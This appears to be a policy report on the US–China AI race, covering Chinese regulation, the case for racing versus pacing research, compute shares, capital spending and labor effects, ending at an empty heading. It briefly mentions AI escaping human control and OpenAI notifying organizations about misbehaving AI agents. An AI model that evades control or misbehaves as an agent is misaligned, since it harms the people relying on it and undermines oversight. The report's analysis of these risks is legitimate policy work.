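The top three companies scored far higher than the Chinese companies. But two of the three Chinese companies scored higher than xAI, and all three scored higher than Mistral, which operates under the European Union's comparatively strict rules. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to how careful a company is. The grades also reward publishing, so a company that tests thoroughly but doesn't publish the results would score badly.

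The Chinese companies mostly leave catastrophic risks to their government. The institute's reviewers called this "complete passivity" and said the companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under. Those rules are in some ways stricter than America's. Since August 2023, a Chinese company that offers generative AI to the public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could sway public opinion. The service's output must also respect "core socialist values", so much of what counts as safety in these assessments is political censorship.

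The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This exemption matters more for the race than how strict the rules are. Until it launches a public service, a lab could use all its compute to make a model more capable, with no safeguards against losing control of it, and break none of these rules. A separate government-backed framework from 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI, but following it is voluntary.

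Beijing treats safety as a condition of selling AI to the public, but restricts its development much less. There are signs that it also sees drawbacks to strict rules. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. The final version, published three months later, asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Regulators may have relaxed the requirement because Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. But the fact that no developer anywhere could have met it was reason enough to drop it.

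There is also little sign of a Chinese counterpart to the September appeals, and Berkowitz observes that nothing similar was happening there. Chinese leaders go to great lengths to control information, which gives them their own reason to fear AI that people can't control, and they agreed to the incident hotline. It is unclear whether they would accept a limit on research, because nobody has yet offered them one that also binds the United States.

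### The argument for staying ahead

The best argument for racing assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one lab does. If the most careful developer stops, a less careful rival takes the lead, and the careful developer loses its influence over how others build AI and its access to the most advanced models, which safety researchers need to study. Amodei accepts this argument even while asking for a slowdown. He considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects a careful leader to draw its rivals into a "race to the top".

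Developers can follow this argument for racing without being greedy or reckless. But it justifies racing only for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals, and any developer can believe that about itself. The index gives Anthropic some grounds for that belief, which a company graded F would lack.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab that races to set a good example also makes its competitors race harder. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks this is a bad trade, since every lab reaches advanced AI sooner and still without adequate precautions. He adds that a lab can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. They disagree about whether Anthropic's example has made other labs safer by more than its speed has made them faster, and nobody has measured either effect.

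Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing advanced AI while China continues, but sees a contradiction in the case for an overwhelming lead. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances, it may also be too powerful for its American makers to control. He also asks how China would react if it saw such a lead coming. A slightly better model would be less likely to provoke an attack or escape control, but it would also give the United States a smaller advantage.

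Another reply is that a country can also keep its lead by slowing its rival down. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz supports three bills in Congress with the same aim. Amodei also thinks the two countries could agree on some limits. He expects a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be easiest, joint standards for testing models before release to be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself to be hardest. He compares this last limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, and argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

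He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but he doesn't want American labs to slow down by more than their lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. If that estimate is right, American labs can't gain even one extra year by slowing down on their own, however well they cooperate with each other. He would also need China's cooperation or tighter controls.

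A six-week delay is much shorter than American labs' lead over Chinese labs. American rivals are often closer behind, which makes them the more immediate obstacle to such a pause. An American lab that refuses even a short delay and blames China is therefore probably giving the wrong reason. A rule that bound every American lab would remove the pressure from domestic rivals without any agreement with China.

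## Where compute and capital go

How far American labs could slow down without falling behind China depends partly on how much compute the United States and China each have. Outsiders have pieced together a rough account of who has the chips and how they use them.

### From the world's chips to a lab's experiments

Epoch AI counts compute in units of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A newer chip that can do twice as many calculations counts as two. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Chips take time to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running at about 16 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five largest labs, which together come to about 38% of that total:

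| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share could be closer to half. Much of the rest probably runs smaller companies' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

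Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI had from the company's disclosure that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. It converted the power to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips matched what Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, gave 1.64 million chips, close to the estimate from power use.

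Anthropic's figure is less certain. It relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, perhaps because its chips were cheaper or because much of its capacity was added late in the year. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s for Anthropic, so a total above a million H100 equivalents is plausible.

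Google DeepMind's share of its parent's compute is hard to estimate. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its AI compute went to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which is equivalent to 1.58 million H100s. These guesses are so uncertain that DeepMind could have had much more compute than OpenAI or much less.

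In 2024, research took about $5 billion of OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion in compute spending, or roughly three quarters. In 2025, spending on research compute rose to about $8 billion, but its share fell to about half. The rest went to inference, presumably because the company had many more customers to serve. At Anthropic, most compute spending still went to research in 2025.

Of every 1,000 H100s running in the world in 2025, OpenAI was using about 109, 54 of them for research. If final training runs took the same 9.6% of its research compute as in 2024, only 5 were used for the final training of released models. Denain and Wu point out that a follower could save a lot of money by learning from the leader which experiments work. Final training would then take a larger share of a follower's research compute than of the leader's. MiniMax's share was larger than OpenAI's, but without its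 video models it falls to about the same as Z.ai's, which was close to OpenAI's. These are shares of spending. Final training probably accounts for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do.

### The bill for the buildout

The biggest spenders are hyperscale operators, companies that build very large data centers for their own cloud and AI work. Chan reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the figure for American technology companies at $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, and says this spending already takes up most of the hyperscale operators' operating profits.

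OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world's supply has roughly tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the supply and both kept quadrupling while the supply kept tripling, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world's spending on chips and data centers more than doubled every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

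Labs have promised to pay for much of this capacity years in advance. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown 47% from the previous quarter, and if it grew that fast every quarter for another year, the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. A lab with bills this large has a strong reason to keep its chips earning money, which makes it harder to set many aside for safety research.

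AI investment has had a modest effect on the American economy so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the money goes to imports. If a company spends $100 on a data center and $70 of that buys foreign equipment, only $30 directly adds to American output. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom that accompanied the construction.

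### Permits, power and public money

For a data center's owner, avoiding delay matters more than most things a government could subsidize. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a one-year delay at an American facility would cost more than a doubling of the price of electricity. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Cheap land or labor makes little difference, because chips and other computing equipment make up most of a data center's cost and sell for similar prices worldwide.

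A government that wants more data centers can therefore do a lot by approving them quickly. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy then chose four of its sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Institute for Progress proposes going further with "Special Compute Zones", where coordinated federal approval would let developers quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. One such cluster would use more than 2.5 times as much power as all of OpenAI's data centers did at the end of 2025.

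China puts more public money into the chips themselves. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. China also builds power plants quickly. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though much of this was wind and solar, which run only part of the time, and most of it serves parts of the economy other than AI. *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece in DC Journal, mentions energy subsidies for data centers and a planned $37 billion "data island" in the city of Wuhu.

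The European Union is planning seven large computing centers, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (Xinhua, November 2026). That is roughly a twentieth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The president of the European Commission said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence.

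### What Chinese labs do with fewer chips

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese factories can't yet make up the difference. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker, produces worse chips and has to throw more of them away. It would need to match machines that only the Dutch firm ASML has managed to build.

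A lab short of chips has good reason to make its models efficient and let others run them. When it releases an open-weight model, customers and cloud companies supply the compute for inference, and the lab can keep its own chips for research. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Export controls may therefore limit which models Chinese labs can train more than how many people use them.

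The Chinese emphasis on efficient models, open releases and applications fits this explanation, but other causes could also have produced it. JPMorganChase describes cheap, "good enough" models and rapid adoption as a deliberate Chinese bet on how to win. Companies with plenty of chips have also released open models, as Meta did with Llama 3, which it trained on 16,000 H100s. A company that is behind can use a free model to attract users however many chips it has.

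Chinese labs are also short of money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies planned to spend more than $160 billion each, on average, in 2026. Among smaller labs, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Even without any US restrictions, neither could have afforded to work on OpenAI's scale. The restrictions may have made investors less willing to fund them, but nobody has measured by how much.

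Recent estimates of the gap between the two countries' models don't settle the matter either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models lag by up to nine months and links this to export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may have grown because the restrictions worked or because American labs sped up, as METR found at Anthropic. It may not have grown at all, since the estimates compare different sets of models.

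A better test would compare Chinese labs that had stockpiled chips before a new restriction with similar labs that hadn't. If only the labs without stockpiles turned to smaller models and applications, the restriction would be the likely cause. New restrictions may soon make this test possible. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, expects Congress to tighten the rules. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a middle path between striking deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls.

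### Whether a nine-to-one lead could pay for safety

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow its AI research and still stay ahead of China because its main advantage is compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, while its models are only a few months ahead. The government could, for example, cap the compute that labs use for research while still letting them put AI to use.

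The argument starts with a comparison of individual labs. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This implies that speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, which is also what Gan assumes in his simulation. The American lab could then give up some of its speed for safety and security:

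| American lab's capability research compute (Chinese lab = 1) | Research speed (Chinese lab = 1) | Share of research compute freed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |

Even in the middle row, the American lab frees several times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic used for safety in July and still keeps pulling ahead. If both labs put half their compute into research, the American lab could match its counterpart by using about 14% of its total compute for capability research. That figure is coincidentally close to the 15% cap on such research that Dean and Larsen estimate would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

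Parrack also considers how much compute each country would have left to run AI after research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research and an American lab matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. The United States could then run far more AI workers and have several defending against each Chinese AI attacker.

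That calculation counts the cost of matching China only once, although American labs mostly do their research separately. Other sources also give different ratios. The shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), 77% of compute for the United States and 12% for China, imply about 6.4 to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* says roughly seven, and Astral Codex Ten says ten. The advantage left over varies accordingly:

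| American compute (China = 1) | Left over if one lab matches China's research | Left over if four labs each match it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 12 times China's | 9 times |
| 7 | 13 times | 10 times |
| 9 | 17 times | 14 times |
| 10 | 19 times | 16 times |

The American advantage in computing power is large in every case, but a lab can't use most of it for safety research. The American total includes chips used to recommend videos or serve unrelated cloud customers. The ratio of computing power between individual labs therefore matters more than the ratio between countries.

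China could shrink the gap between labs by combining its companies' chips in a single program, an objection Parrack also raises. If the United States and China have 89% of the 16 million H100s running worldwide, as RAND's shares imply, and the United States has nine for every one in China, then China has about 1.4 million. A program with half of those would have 0.71 million, while OpenAI used about 0.87 million for research at the end of 2025. OpenAI's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 11% faster. It could free just 18% of its research compute without falling behind.

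The nine-to-one argument is much weaker against a single national program than against today's separate Chinese companies. But pooling chips would put a heavy burden on those companies, which would lose chips they use to serve customers and would have to make different types of chips in scattered data centers work together. The United States could respond by combining its own labs' research, but the labs are rivals and might refuse.

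CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns (2025) that smuggled chips are eroding the American lead. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, smuggling that increased China's total by half would cut the ratio to six to one. To cut it to three to one, China would have to triple its original total, adding compute equal to 22% of America's. Smugglers would struggle to move that much, but China might buy it legally if Washington relaxed its export controls. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could also matter, because counts of chips inside China exclude them.

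Smugglers could do more damage by supplying a single lab. If a Chinese lab with 100 units of compute acquired another 50, an American lab with 350 would have 2.3 times as much instead of 3.5, and the American lab's speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. That would leave it some room for safety, but much less than before.

**Theft.** Parrack accepts that a lead is nearly worthless if a rival can copy it overnight. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) was written after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that revived the argument over how much Chinese labs owe to American ones. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from them. A rival that steals a finished model gains even more, because it can skip the research entirely.

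Theft also weakens the case for racing. If China can copy each advance, American labs gain little lasting advantage from making the next one sooner, and would do better to protect what they have. Parrack argues that slower research would give them time to do so. The United States could still run many more copies of a stolen model than China could. But an attacker may need only a few copies to break into a power grid, so a ninefold advantage helps less in defense than in commerce.

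Pacing might also slow a lab less than it seems to. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks or months to its pauses, its cancelled release and failed training runs, and it has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving AI agents. A lab that works at full speed but loses ten weeks of the year to such setbacks gets about as much done as one that works steadily at 81% of full speed. This supports Parrack's case only if slower labs have fewer accidents, which is likely but unproven.

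The arithmetic supports a much larger safety budget than labs have now, as long as China's compute stays divided among companies and the chip controls hold. But it doesn't give any lab a reason to spend the money, because America's lead over China doesn't protect OpenAI from competition with Anthropic. The Institute for Progress says American developers are "locked in a race with each other" and risk falling behind if they pay for enough security to keep out Chinese state hackers.

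### How much of the buildout is because of China

Hyperscale operators increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. Customer demand seems to account for much of the spending on AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% that year because labs wanted more chips than they could get. The spending also took off about two years before American alarm about China peaked, which suggests that fear of China wasn't the main reason for it. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The alarm peaked in January 2025, when a model from DeepSeek led the Senate's Democratic leader to speak of a "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).

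Companies are also building computing capacity in response to their rivals. Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of its search business, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised his researchers "by far the greatest compute per researcher". In the leaked memo, OpenAI compared its capacity with Anthropic's to impress investors. The effect of this rivalry is hard to separate from that of customer demand because the companies compete for the same customers. A company with no rivals would probably build less and charge more.

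AI companies sometimes put profit ahead of rivalry. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. If SpaceX cared only about building the best model, it would have kept those chips for itself.

Cheap finance probably matters more for the labs than for the hyperscale operators that build most of the data centers, because those operators can cover much of the cost from their profits. Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and its commitments are many times its yearly revenue, so it depends on investors who expect rapid growth. If investors lost confidence, the labs would have to cut back even if China were catching up.

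Rivalry between states is clearest where governments spend their own money. China would have less reason to fund chip factories if it could buy all the American chips it wanted, and Europe's leaders present their gigafactories as a way to depend less on other countries. In the United States, officials invoke the race mostly to justify helping companies. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* quotes a 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance promised that the most powerful AI would be built in America with American chips.

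The writer Garrison Lovely argues in AI Frontiers that the AI race could be stopped but that business interests stand in the way. A company that cites China to win a permit may have planned the data center anyway. Whether it is investing because of China depends on what it would do without Chinese competition. Most American data centers would probably still go ahead, because they would still have customers and their owners would still face American rivals. A defense project, or a data center with costly protection against foreign spies, might not.

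Citing competition with China can still affect how much companies build. If it gets a data center approved a year sooner, the owner avoids a delay that would have cost more than a doubling of its electricity price would, and some projects may be worthwhile only because of that. Rivalry with China therefore probably affects when and where American companies build more than whether they build at all. Nobody has estimated how much of this building it accounts for, and a good estimate would need to compare similar projects that did and did not receive faster approval.

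### What gets less compute and electricity

Higher chip prices hurt buyers whose budgets don't grow with the AI market. Suppose a university has $1 million a year to rent chips at $2 an hour. That pays for about 57 chips for the full year. If the price rises by 30%, it pays for only 44. The university may still be able to rent more chips than it could in 2023, when an H100 cost about $3 an hour, but OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the following two years. Academic researchers who want to check a lab's claims about its largest models therefore fall further behind the lab even in years when they can afford more chips.

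Inside Google and Meta, frontier research competes for computing power with products that already make money. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business rather than to generative AI. It then hired heavily for its new lab and may have shifted more chips there. Some of the compute diverted to the race would otherwise have been used to choose advertisements, and losing that use harms the public less than cancelling a medical study would.

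Electricity use is harder to attribute to AI, because the available totals cover data centers of every kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts their consumption in 2024 at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States and 140 in China. A data center operator who would rather pay double for electricity than wait a year can outbid most factories for a scarce grid connection. If utilities can't add power plants and lines quickly enough to supply both, the factory waits, or households and other businesses pay more.

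## Where researchers and construction workers go

Data centers need electricians to wire them, and AI labs need researchers to decide what to run on the chips inside. Employers have raised pay for both groups. Higher pay can attract new people to an occupation or draw existing workers away from employers who pay less, such as universities, public institutes and homebuilders.

### From universities to technology companies

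The pay gap between universities and industry widened well before ChatGPT. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records of their jobs and earnings. In 2015 dollars and excluding unexercised stock options, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The rise in industry pay began in the early 2010s, when neural networks became much better at recognizing images, so alarm about China probably didn't start it.

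By 2019, 68% of these researchers worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001. The number in industry grew about 2.4-fold between the first decade and the second, from 7,500 to 18,000. Suppose there were 100 researchers at the start, 48 in industry and 52 in universities. If industry's 48 grew 2.4-fold to 115 and made up 68% of the new total, universities would have 54. This estimate is rough because it mixes decade averages with single-year figures, but it suggests that most of the field's growth was in industry and that universities didn't shrink. The records don't show how many of the newcomers came for the money.

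*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows the careers of 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after finishing fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share at six large technology firms rose from 5% to 11%.

They also tested what the firms look for, using a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' ratings. They compared first-time authors whose papers the conference accepted with similar authors whose equally rated papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance doesn't make anyone a better researcher, so at least some of this hiring redirects people who were already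 trained.

Five years after moving to one of the six firms, researchers were publishing about 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers each year as a result. The true loss would be smaller if researchers had published unusually fast to get hired, and larger if their output would have kept rising had they not moved. Those who joined the firms produced more highly cited AI papers, so the important work lost is mainly in other areas of computer science.

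Neither study is a good guide to the race since 2022. The earnings data end in 2021, and the six firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Hiring at the labs and by the people who check them

Job advertisements provide more recent data. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. That would mean roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales. The number of openings may differ from the number of people hired, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

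Epoch AI now archives both companies' job postings every day. Outsiders who define safety jobs consistently could use the archive to check whether a lab advertises fewer of them after a rival releases a better model.

Some of the competition for talent only moves researchers from one lab to another. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 moves between five labs from January 2025 to August 2026, counting only those reported publicly. Meta hired a wave of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025, and a year later more were heading to Anthropic or back to OpenAI. These moves don't add frontier researchers, but they can still speed up the race, because new recruits know which experiments failed at their previous lab.

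If a lab hires ten evaluators from METR, its safety team grows by ten, but the total number of safety researchers stays the same and METR has ten fewer people to check the lab's claims. The ten may do more good at the lab, where they have more compute and can study unreleased models, but they lose their independence. Moving people from capability research to safety research does increase the total, and it also slows capability research. In 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, equal to over a quarter of the safety staff Olson had counted at four labs.

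Newcomers would also add to the total, but few openings seem to suit them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a count of jobs at AI safety organizations, found that 11 of 69 openings stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. The sample is small. The accompanying *Coverage roster* lists 3 openings at METR, 12 at Apollo Research (another group that tests models) and 6 at the British government's institute. Organizations this small have few senior people to supervise beginners, so extra money might at first lead them to bid for the same experienced researchers.

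A public institute also has to compete with the labs' pay. Judging by university salaries, that is hard, although some researchers will accept much less in return for independence or a public mission.

### Researchers from China

American companies have relied heavily on researchers born abroad. According to Akcigit and colleagues, people born in China made up 15% of AI researchers in American industry in the 2000s and 19% in the following decade. Their number grew by about 2,300, which was 22% of the total growth, while American-born researchers accounted for 41%.

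Visa rules can limit the supply of researchers no matter how much a lab pays. AAU, an association of research universities, reports that the Trump administration ordered tighter screening of foreign students and that the State Department abruptly began revoking student visas. It also describes a survey-based study that linked these conditions to growing pessimism among young scientists. Pessimism is weaker evidence of a loss of researchers than actual departures would be, since many people who think about leaving stay.

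A government might accept that loss to make it harder for China to steal research, but the researchers it turns away may work for Chinese labs. China also depends less on researchers trained in America than it once did. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of weather forecasting with lessons for AI, describes DeepSeek as staffed entirely by domestic researchers, many of whom had never studied or worked at a university abroad. The United States was still slightly ahead as a destination for top researchers in 2024.

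American labs can still pay more. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, so they would struggle to match the highest American offers. Tighter US visa rules would waste some of that advantage. Visa rules may be the most direct way that rivalry between states affects hiring, because governments control who can enter the country.

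### How many builders, and at what pay

A large data center needs thousands of construction workers for a few years. Construction Digital's *How are Data Centres Supporting Local Construction Workers?* reports that more than 8,000 have worked on Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, since 2024, and that Oracle expects to create about 4,000 construction jobs at each of its New Mexico and Wisconsin sites.

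National totals are less precise, because employment statistics don't separate data centers from other buildings. Goldman Sachs finds that construction jobs exposed to the buildout, such as those at electrical and air-conditioning contractors, have increased by 216,000 since 2022, but some of those workers build offices and hospitals. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* cites the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, which forecast 4.7 million temporary construction jobs, more than 20 times the measured increase.

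CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* makes a more modest forecast that the country will need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030, depending on how fast AI grows. It estimates that each megawatt of AI capacity takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt cluster like those the Institute for Progress proposes would need 9 million hours, or about 2,250 electricians working full time for two years.

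Paoli (2025), in *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*, reports that workers on the hiring platform Skillit earn an average of $81,800 on data centers and $62,000 on other projects. The 32% gap is in hourly pay, so longer hours alone don't explain it, but data centers may use more of the best-paid trades. Revelio Labs' *Data Centers are Spreading the AI Boom Beyond Tech Hubs* (2026) reports a premium of 20% to 40% for the skills needed to run a data center, so it isn't evidence about builders' pay.

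Electricians can get much larger raises where they are scarce. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much. That figure is one local electrician's estimate, according to the Chinese newspaper 金融时报's *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), which also reports that one firm lost 42 electricians in a day.

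Wage statistics cover far more workers and show a smaller effect. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG. In the 12 states with the most data center construction, pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% for all American workers. Over two years, that adds up to a gap of about 6%.

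Natural disasters also create a sudden need for builders. *The Price of Disaster* (2025) compared Texas counties hit by Hurricane Harvey with counties that weren't, and found that construction wages rose about 5% to 8% for two years. KPMG's gap is about the same size, although the firm compared the trades with the whole economy rather than with the same trades in other states. Brookings found no effect of data center construction on wages at the county level. A few sites can pay a large premium even if the area's average wage changes little or not at all.

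Competition probably accounts for part of the premium, because it makes delay expensive. According to Paoli, some builders now finish in six months what used to take a couple of years. Paying 8,000 workers Skillit's premium of $19,800 each for a year would cost $158 million. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, worth up to $15 billion a year, could bring in that much in about four days. An owner with no rivals would still want the rent early, but would worry less about losing the customer.

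### The work that data centers displace

Suppose a data center hires 1,500 construction workers, of whom 1,000 leave other projects in the area. The area gains only 500 construction jobs. If 200 of those 500 came from projects elsewhere in the country, the national gain is smaller still:

| Previous situation | Workers hired | Local gain in construction jobs | National gain in construction jobs |
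|---|---|---|---|
| On other local projects | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| On projects in other regions | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Unemployed or newly trained | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | 300 |

The gain grows if the projects that lost workers can replace them. If local projects fill 400 of their 1,000 vacancies with people who were out of work, the local gain rises to 900. But the damage can also extend beyond the jobs left vacant, since a homebuilder that loses its electricians may have no work for its plasterers.

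Many published job estimates leave out displacement, counting everyone a project employs even if they left other work to join it. For example, AGC's *Data Centers*, a page from the largest contractors' association, cites a study estimating that one Ohio project could support nearly 9,700 construction jobs. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, a 2026 review, notes that methods accounting for displacement typically find smaller net effects.

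Contractors who work on houses cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices added 80,600, according to federal figures that Osmonbekov reports. Even if everyone who left homebuilding had taken one of the new jobs, about two thirds of those jobs would have gone to people from elsewhere. The figures also don't show when an electrician leaves a factory project for a data center, because both jobs are in the same category.

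In a September 2026 survey, an average of 47% of homebuilders reported being short of workers in each of nine trades. That was a higher share than at any time in the boom of 2004 to 2006, although builders were starting far fewer homes. Data centers are one explanation, and immigration policy is another. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump's immigration crackdown has largely cut off a traditional source of construction workers. Losing workers can hurt housing, whether or not data centers are taking them. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement reduced the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes, and prices for new homes of similar quality rose 12% to 17% within three years.

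Ken Simonson, AGC's chief economist, doubts that data centers alone explain the slump in homebuilding and mostly blames high mortgage rates and house prices. A worldwide survey in Intelligent Data Centres also found that over 79% of hospitality, residential and commercial construction markets had enough contractors or some to spare, while more than 70% of markets were short of them for data centers. But a worldwide average could easily hide shortages in places like Abilene or northern Virginia.

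Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that building permits rose by 16.1% after a county's first data center opened, compared with similar counties. This doesn't rule out harm to housing, because they measured the change from the opening, when most of the builders had already left. Crews could have been scarce during construction and plentiful afterward.

**Factories and energy.** Spending on data center construction jumped in October 2026 while spending on factories fell (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). This is weak evidence that data centers drew workers away from factory construction, because companies may have wanted fewer factories. There is more direct evidence from the Federal Reserve's business contacts. In July, oilfield companies around Dallas said they were losing skilled workers to AI projects and power generation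 (Axios, 2026). Power projects therefore seem to be taking oilfield workers too, and competing with data centers for them.

Other builders may also pay more even if they keep their crews. Oxford Economics finds that building costs rose over 7% in a year in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with 3.9% nationally. Materials account for some of the increase, since data centers also need steel and transformers.

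### How quickly each workforce can grow

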